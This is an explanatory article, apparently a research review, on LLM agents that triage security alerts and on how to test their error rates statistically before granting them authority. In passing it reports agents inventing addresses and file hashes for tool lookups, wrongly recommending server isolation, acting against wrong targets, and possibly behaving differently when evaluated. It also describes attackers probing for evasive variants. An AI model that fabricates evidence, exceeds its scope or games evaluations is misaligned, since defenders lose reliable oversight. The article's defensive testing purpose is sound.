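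The third tool looks for machines whose monitoring software has stopped reporting and drafts an email to each owner for a person to approve. Getting these machines reporting again could also reduce the number of searches that mislead a triage agent by returning no results.

None of the tools closes alerts or isolates machines. Analysts reported that better queries gave them more evidence and reduced the need to contact users and wait for a reply. They kept putting off writing down the team's methods until the SOC director required it. A month after the students left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. Hahn and colleagues didn't measure error rates, so their study is evidence that a team can find such tools useful, but not that the tools' output is reliable.

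In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an agent they built to investigate whole tickets in a university SOC where students do the first round of triage. The agent used gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, running on the SOC's own machines. It searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses, identified the device involved and wrote a report with a verdict for an analyst to review.

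The researchers handled eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated the order. Averages calculated from their published times show how much the order mattered:

| Order | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Agent first (4 tickets) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes |

Banstola and colleagues report a saving of about 40%, although their totals give 36%. The apparent saving was 56% when the agent handled a ticket second and only 4% when it handled it first, because whoever goes second already knows the case. Comparing only first attempts gives a saving of 37%, but the two groups contained different tickets, with only four in each. Only the agent's builders tested it, as they acknowledge.

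The times don't measure whether the agent's verdicts were right, and at least one was wrong. An alert warned of a possible database attack using the command REVERSE. The agent relied on the alert's wording and a poor reputation score for the visitor's address, answered "malicious" and recommended isolating the server. An analyst told it to look at the traffic, which was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename. The agent then changed its verdict. The published prompt warns against relying too heavily on reputation scores, but Banstola and colleagues don't say whether they added the warning before or after the mistake.

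Several of the same researchers tested a similar agent on ten tickets. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent found relevant intelligence for eight of them. That is a success rate of 80%, but with only ten tickets the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. On the other two tickets, the agent sometimes made up addresses, file fingerprints or domain names and sent them to real lookup tools, which led to incorrect reports. The made-up values were found in the logs of the agent's tool calls. Ordinary code could prevent much of this by refusing to look up anything that doesn't appear in the ticket or in an earlier search result.

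### Query logs, surveys and sales claims

A 2025 study by Singh and colleagues recorded everyday use of GPT-4 at a managed security provider, a company that runs security for its customers. Over ten months, 45 analysts sent the model 3,090 queries, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field by Thurner and colleagues. The largest group of queries, 31%, involved understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% involved writing or editing text. The average analyst sent about seven queries a month, so the model can't have been involved in most alerts. Thurner and colleagues add that analysts mostly wanted explanations and context, not high-stakes decisions.

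A survey by Dropzone AI, reported in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, suggests much greater autonomy. In it, 39% of respondents had AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Dropzone sells agents that investigate alerts, so it benefits if buyers believe their competitors already have them. It also benefits from the survey's finding that 55% of alerts are never investigated. The article doesn't say how many people took part or how Dropzone chose them.

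"Autonomous investigation" may also be narrower than the term suggests. Dropzone's Brett Candon told ITPro that the company's agent only collects evidence and can't change anything in the customer's systems. This is compatible with what *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) found across studies: practitioners consistently see AI as an aid to their work, not as something that acts independently.

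Vendors' performance claims need similar caution. In a 2023 Microsoft trial with 149 novice analysts, those using the company's Security Copilot worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate than those without it. Microsoft was testing its own product, the participants knew whether they had it, and the results weren't peer-reviewed. Experienced analysts may also benefit less than novices.

An agent can have high accuracy and still miss attacks, so a buyer given an accuracy figure needs to ask how many real attacks the test contained, how many the agent caught, and how the vendor knew which alerts were attacks.

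None of these field studies measured the miss rate of an agent that closes alerts or acts without review. Begimher and colleagues could count their agent's misses only because they had staged the attacks themselves, whereas a working SOC has no complete list of the attacks against it.

### Why a SOC rarely sees its own misses

Analysts discover a false alarm when they read it, but they rarely reopen a closed alert. If an alert that stays closed was a real attack, its true label remains unknown, and it counts as a correct closure in the SOC's statistics.

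In 18 of the posts that Nath and colleagues studied, practitioners praised LLMs for sorting alerts accurately or removing false positives. One reported that a tool reduced half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day. That person can judge the alerts the tool passes on, but has no similar way to judge the alerts and events it filters out.

A team can look for misses by auditing a random sample of closed alerts. The agent in the earlier example wrongly closes an average of 0.3 attacks a day, among about 7,300 closures. If the team audits 1% of them, it rechecks 73 alerts a day and can expect to find:

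0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 missed attacks a day

Even an auditor who never errs would find only one attack every 333 days, and in that time the agent closes about 100. At ten minutes per alert, the team would spend roughly 4,000 hours to find it. An auditor who recognises 85% to 90% of attacks, the range Begimher and colleagues give for human analysts, would need 370 to 392 days to find one.

An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The team has about a one-in-three chance of finding no missed attacks in a whole year, even though the agent misses about 110. A year without findings would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 0.8 attacks a day, so the team couldn't tell whether its agent's recall was 97% or 92%.

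Some misses come to light in other ways, such as a later alert from the same intrusion, a ransom demand or a warning from outside. These mostly reveal attackers who make themselves noticed, so someone who copies data quietly may never be counted. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) plants simulated attacks, which give the team cases with known answers.

### Where practice has outrun the evidence

Practitioners are reluctant to let models contain threats, and the experimental results are consistent with that caution. Every model in OpenSec acted against a wrong target in at least 45% of its episodes. Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees also wanted models to err towards false alarms, which would counter the main fault of the simple agents in Tsegai and colleagues' test. One analyst disagreed about containment, arguing that an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day, while a delay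 may be worse. That is a reasonable argument for automating low-impact, reversible actions, but not for automating the isolation of a payment server.

Several interviewees went beyond the evidence in believing that an LLM will always fail on a sophisticated attack it hasn't seen before. The triage experiments mostly used known techniques, so they can't show whether this is true. Missing context only partly explains the errors. Most of the misses in Tsegai and colleagues' test came after the agent had found some records, so giving a model more data won't necessarily correct its judgement.

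The teams that let a model close low-impact alerts without human review have gone further than the evidence supports. They may be getting good results, but an alert's impact isn't always clear until someone investigates, and the first sign of a serious intrusion can be a minor alert. The few teams that let a model isolate machines have also gone further than the evidence supports, since their posts don't include a count of wrong or missed actions.

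Even the more cautious teams depend on a person noticing when the model is wrong, and these field studies didn't measure how well people do this. The analyst in the university SOC caught a false accusation that a single web request could disprove. A real attack that the model dismisses with a plausible explanation is harder to catch, especially for a tired or junior analyst. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model, while the researchers vary the explanations and confidence it gives. The results would help a team decide which alerts a junior analyst can safely review alone.

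## How to test reliability before deployment

A working SOC can't count the attacks its agent misses, so a team has to measure error rates on cases with known answers before it gives the agent any authority. Suppose a company with 3,000 laptops wants an agent that closes harmless alerts and isolates infected laptops without asking anyone.

### Listing and ranking the decisions

The team first lists every decision the model would make. The list includes obvious decisions, such as closing alerts and isolating laptops, and less obvious ones, such as when to escalate, when to stop searching and what to do when a search fails. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

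In practice, a wrongly closed alert is harder to reverse than a wrongly isolated laptop, even though isolation looks more drastic. The employee notices the isolation at once, and the help desk can reconnect the laptop in minutes. One click reopens an alert, but nobody will do so without a reason to doubt the closure. Isolating one laptop is a nuisance, but isolating 500 could stop the company working. A limit in ordinary code, such as five isolations an hour, prevents this whatever the model decides.

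The company then sets a tolerable rate for each error. The rates here are invented examples. The last column gives the number of test cases the agent must complete without an error to support each rate.

| Error | Likely harm | Tolerable rate | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates a harmless alert | Five minutes of an analyst's time | 30% of harmless alerts | 9 |
| Isolates a harmless laptop | An employee loses an hour | 2% of isolations | 149 |
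| Closes an alert about an attack on an ordinary laptop | An intruder keeps one machine, probably until a later alert | 5% of such attacks | 59 |
| Closes an alert about an attack on an administrator's account | An intruder controls the network | 0.1% of such attacks | 2,995 |

### What an error-free test proves

If an agent's true error rate is p, it gets through n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

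upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an agent makes no mistakes in 40 trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 7.2%. An agent with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake in 40 trials more than 95% of the time. Forty clean trials therefore can't rule out an agent that fails one time in 20. Getting the bound below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes 2,995 clean trials.

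The same reasoning gives a lower bound on recall. If an agent catches two attacks out of two, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/2), or 22%, so the agent could still miss more than three-quarters of such attacks.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good agents. An agent that misses 3% of attacks on ordinary laptops is within the company's 5% limit, but it would get through 59 trials without a miss only 17% of the time. In a larger test that allows up to 23 misses in 650 trials, the same agent would pass about 82% of the time, while an agent at the 5% limit would still fail about 95% of the time.

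The company knows before testing that it can't show the agent meets the 0.1% limit for administrators' accounts, because it can't build the 2,995 different attacks this would require. It therefore has people handle those alerts, using ordinary code to recognise the accounts and pass the alerts on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

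### Building the test groups

Each rare situation needs its own sample, because a perfect score on 300 attacks is little evidence about a type of attack that appears only twice. Even for larger groups, the estimate is less certain than for the full set. In SIR-Bench, the AWS agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, which gives an upper bound of about 4.6% on its miss rate if the cases were independent. It missed two of the 54 attacks that used malicious files, and the bound for that group is 11%.

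The company in the example could use these groups:

| Group | What the testers do | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rare attacks | Carry out techniques the SOC seldom sees, with a separate sample for each | The agent escalates the alert or isolates the right laptop |
| Misleading evidence | Plant fake security advisories, or time an attack to look like a backup | The agent reaches the same verdict as without the deception |
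| Failed tools | Make searches time out or return nothing, and take the laptop inventory offline | The agent reports the failure and escalates |
| Refusals | Put real attack code in the logs | Another model or a person takes over |
| Fallback model | Switch off the main model | The backup gives a complete verdict and meets the same error limits |

The fallback model needs the full set of tests, because it will make all the decisions while the main model is down. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists switching to a weaker model among the changes that can reduce accuracy without setting off an alarm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends testing how defence continues when an AI tool fails, including fallback and escalation arrangements. It also warns that vendors' demonstrations aren't enough, and advises organisations to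 test in their own environment with noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity.

Each 95% bound on a group's error rate has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one bound is too low grows with the number of groups, and with ten independent groups it can reach 40%. To keep that chance to 5%, the team needs a 99.5% bound for each group. For a 5% error limit, that raises the number of error-free trials needed per group from 59 to 104.

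To make the test cases in SIR-Bench realistic, Begimher and colleagues launched attacks from a machine in a separate cloud account, so that the traffic came from outside as it would in a real intrusion. They kept the steps in their original order but compressed the time between them. This makes testing practical, but a slow attack may be easier to recognise when its traces are close together, so the company would also need some cases that unfold over days.

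### Repeated runs and independent cases

Each case needs several runs. If the agent misses a particular attack one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem and ten runs have a 65% chance.

However, ten runs on each of 100 cases shouldn't be counted as 1,000 independent cases. Suppose the agent always misses one type of attack, which makes up 2% of all attacks. A random sample of 100 attacks will contain none of that type 13% of the time. The agent could then succeed in all 1,000 runs, and a team that treated them as independent would report an upper bound of 0.3% on the miss rate, far below the true rate of 2%. A sample of 1,000 different attacks would almost certainly include some of that type.

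Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = total runs / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of runs per case, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same case. The 1,000 runs count as 1,000 independent runs if ρ is 0, about 182 if ρ is 0.5, and 100 if ρ is 1. A team can estimate ρ only if the results include both successes and failures. If every run succeeds, the safe choice is to count only the 100 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

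Variations on one attack have the same problem. SIR-Bench has about six cases per incident pattern. If results within each pattern had a correlation of 0.5, its 794 cases would give as much information as about 220 independent ones. Begimher and colleagues report that their SIR-Bench results varied by 1 to 3 percentage points over ten runs. That spread reflects the agent's randomness on these cases and doesn't show how much its score would change on new ones.

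### Errors in the grading

A program can check whether the agent isolated the right laptop by comparing its action with an answer key. Grading a written report is harder, and testers often use a second language model to do it. Begimher and colleagues tried using a language model to match an agent's findings to the expected ones but abandoned it because people often disagreed with its decisions.

They chose ROUGE-L instead, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. A finding counts as a match if it scores above 0.42, the threshold that agreed best with human judgement (91.3%). The method is fast and always gives the same score for the same texts, but it ignores meaning. "Daryl's account was compromised" and "Daryl's account was not compromised" would score about 0.89 against each other, so the program would accept the opposite of the correct finding.

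Scoring formulas can contain mistakes too. Begimher and colleagues combine detection and the rejection of false alarms into one score meant to give much more weight to detection. Their printed formula has two terms swapped and would give their agent 0.75. Their reported score of 0.942 fits the intended formula, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version. A team that copied the printed formula would reward agents for closing alerts.

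Small grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of cases, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly marks 2% of correct answers as failures. The measured failure rate would be 2.1%, and about 96% of the reported failures would be the grader's mistakes. People can correct this by checking every reported failure. They also need to check a sample of passes to find failures the grader missed. If they check 60 passes and find nothing wrong, up to 4.9% of passes could still be failures.

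The labels used to score an agent can also be wrong. The engineers who labelled SIR-Bench agreed on 94.2% of triage decisions before they discussed their differences. Testers know the right answer when they carry out an attack themselves, but the label on an old alert from the company's records is somebody's judgement. If experts disagree on about 6% of such alerts, those labels can't confirm that an agent has an error rate of 1%.

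### Shadow mode and planted attacks

Laboratory cases leave out much of what is specific to the company's network. In shadow mode, the agent works on live alerts and records what it would have done, while analysts make the decisions without seeing its verdicts. If they saw the verdicts first, some would agree with them by default, and the comparison would lose its value. A senior analyst then reviews every case where the agent and the analysts disagreed.

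Comparing the agent's decisions with the analysts' is a good way to measure how many harmless alerts the agent would escalate and how many laptops it would wrongly isolate. It is less useful for measuring missed attacks, because an attack that both miss produces no disagreement.

A method that biologists use to count wild animals, capture-recapture, can estimate how many attacks both missed. Suppose the analysts find 260 attacks, the agent finds 290, and 252 appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

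260 × 290 / 252 ≈ 299

The two lists together contain 298 different attacks, so the estimate implies that about one attack is on neither list. But the calculation assumes that the agent and the analysts miss attacks independently. An attack that leaves few traces is hard for both to find, so the real number of attacks missed by both could be much higher.

Testers can add cases with known answers to live data by carrying out controlled attacks on spare laptops. Only a few people know which alerts belong to the test. At five attacks a week, the company would reach 59 attacks in about 12 weeks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that LLM agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so the spare laptops should look like any others, without names like "test-01" that could reveal the test.

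### Granting authority in stages

The company could extend the agent's authority in four stages:

1. The agent runs in shadow mode.
2. It recommends closures and isolations, and a person approves each one.
3. It isolates ordinary laptops by itself, up to five an hour, and a person reviews each isolation within the hour.
4. It also closes certain narrowly defined types of alert about ordinary laptops, while the planted attacks continue.

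The agent takes over isolation before closing alerts because employees report a wrongly isolated laptop, while a wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed. Before taking over each decision, the agent must have met the error limit for that decision in every group that applies to it.

The company also needs to decide in advance when to take authority away from the agent. It might return the agent to stage 3 if it misses two or more of the 20 attacks that testers plant in a month. An agent with a 3% miss rate would trigger this rule in about 12% of months, and one with a 15% miss rate in about 82%. A false trigger gives the analysts some extra work, but that is worth accepting to catch a serious decline.

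### Testing again after a change

A new model, prompt or tool can change any of the agent's decisions, so earlier test results may not carry over. Vinay cites research in which new model versions or settings broke behaviour that had been stable, but the paper classifies failures and doesn't measure how often this happens. A provider may also update a hosted model without the customer doing anything. The company should keep the model version fixed where the provider allows it and run a small set of known cases every day to detect changes.

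After a change, the team should compare the old and new versions case by case. Even if both miss nine of 300 attacks, the new version may miss nine that the old one caught. The team should also keep the old version available, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend being able to return to a version with known behaviour.

Rerunning 3,000 test cases would cost about 330 dollars at the 11 cents per alert that Tsegai and colleagues report for AIDA. New cases with known answers cost much more to produce, but the team needs some for each rerun because engineers will have adjusted the agent to do well on the old ones.

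### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Engineers faced the same sample-size problem with aircraft software decades ago. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that software meets this target would take about three billion hours without a failure. That is around 340,000 years for one copy, or 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once.

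Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered whether several separately written programs could solve the problem. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases and fail independently, both will fail together only once in 100 million. But confirming their independence at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the combined rate directly. The same difficulty applies to a council of language models, and the agents in the triage experiments did tend to miss the same attacks.

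Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much a clean record reveals about future performance. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, then after n clean trials the chance that the next n will also be clean is:

(n + 1) / (2n + 1), or about 50%

An agent that has caught 1,000 independent test attacks in a row therefore has only about an even chance of catching the next 1,000 without a miss. Other evidence can justify more confidence, such as a proof that a simple program always meets its specification, but nobody can give a comparable proof for a large language model's judgement.

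A SOC doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, but independent attack cases are so expensive to produce that testing usually can't demonstrate even one in 1,000. The practical response is to depend less on the model where an error would be severe. For example, if the agent's account has no permission to isolate servers, the company doesn't have to show through testing that the model would never try to.

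### Forecasting failures that haven't happened

A count of successes and failures doesn't show how close an agent came to missing the attacks it caught. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this kind of information to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. It measures the probability that each question produces a harmful answer, and studies how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions.

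Applied to triage, the method would work like this:

1. Run the agent many times on each test attack and record p, the share of runs that miss it.
2. Take the ten attacks with the highest values of p.
3. Fit a straight line to ln(−ln p) against ln n, where the attack in question is the worst in n.
4. Extend the line to a larger n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. In the following invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of attacks multiplies −ln p by two-thirds:

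| Worst attack in | −ln p | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 100 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 12.9% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.36 | 25.6% |

In a single run through these 1,000 attacks, the agent would miss less than one on average, so it could easily get a perfect score. But according to the forecast, 100,000 attacks will probably include one that the agent misses a quarter of the time.

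Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample. Underestimates matter because they create false confidence.

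Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer, which a program can read from the model without repeated sampling. A triage agent takes many steps, so a tester would have to run it repeatedly. A smaller experiment did use repeated sampling, but on single answers rather than long investigations. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst question would produce dangerous instructions in more than half of its samples. Running an agent 100 times on each of 1,000 attacks would cost about $11,000 at AIDA's price, which a large company could afford.

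The method assumes that test questions and later questions come from the same source, an assumption that a company merger could break by accident. The forecasts also depend on only ten values, so one unusual case can shift them. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about 1,000 times beyond their sample, because checking larger forecasts would have cost too much.

### When the attacker chooses the case

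An attacker can deliberately break the assumption that test cases and real cases come from the same source. If 1% of the variations on an attack get past the agent, an attacker who makes 299 independent attempts in private has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The defender would need the same number of trials, all without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. After finding one successful variation, the attacker can reuse it, and if the agent misses it every time, the failure rate against that attacker is 100%.

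Random testing measures how the agent handles cases that aren't chosen to target its weaknesses, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their questions to the model.

Deliberately searching for failures is a better test of this risk. The company can give a red team, which attacks systems with the owner's permission, a copy of the agent and a fixed budget, then record how many attempts or hours the team needs to succeed. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare to occur in normal use. That is a drawback when forecasting accidents, but a rare failure is still useful to an attacker who can produce it at will. The result measures effort, not a failure rate, and a more skilled attacker might need less. If the red team finds nothing, it may have searched in the wrong place.

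### What official guidance recommends

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the main joint guidance on AI agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They say an agent should stop and escalate when it is uncertain, and should need a person's approval before any high-impact action. They also recommend testing edge cases and deliberately causing failures before deployment, but they don't specify a tolerable error rate or sample size. Nor do they say whether closing security alerts counts as a low-risk task.

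The Australian Signals Directorate's guide to AI in cyber defence is more specific about automatic responses. It recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" but also accepts autonomous actions that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Isolating a laptop changes the state of the network, so the first rule seems to require approval each time, while the second seems to let the agent act alone. The company could reasonably treat a written list of eligible laptops and conditions as approval in advance.

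On 24 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations should start with lower-risk uses and extend an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance improve. It also recommends mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent. The company should test its off switch while the agent is working and confirm that staff can still reconnect isolated laptops afterwards.

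In the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that current evaluations may be sensitive to small changes in meaning and reflect only part of real conditions. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. They refer readers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for managing AI risks more generally.

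Separate guidance covers operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical processes such as dams, water treatment and traffic. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, applies to language models and agents as well as other machine learning. It has four principles: understanding AI's risks, considering whether its use is justified, establishing governance and testing, and building in oversight and failsafes. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the final part stresses human involvement in decisions, failsafes and anomaly detection.

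The agencies note that organisations usually use language models in their business networks and simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. They warn that a model may become less accurate when a production process changes, that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

This affects how the company ranks its decisions. If one of its 3,000 laptops controls a production line, isolating it could halt a physical process that the help desk can't restart by reconnecting the laptop. The company should take that laptop off the agent's list and let someone who knows the equipment decide whether to isolate it.
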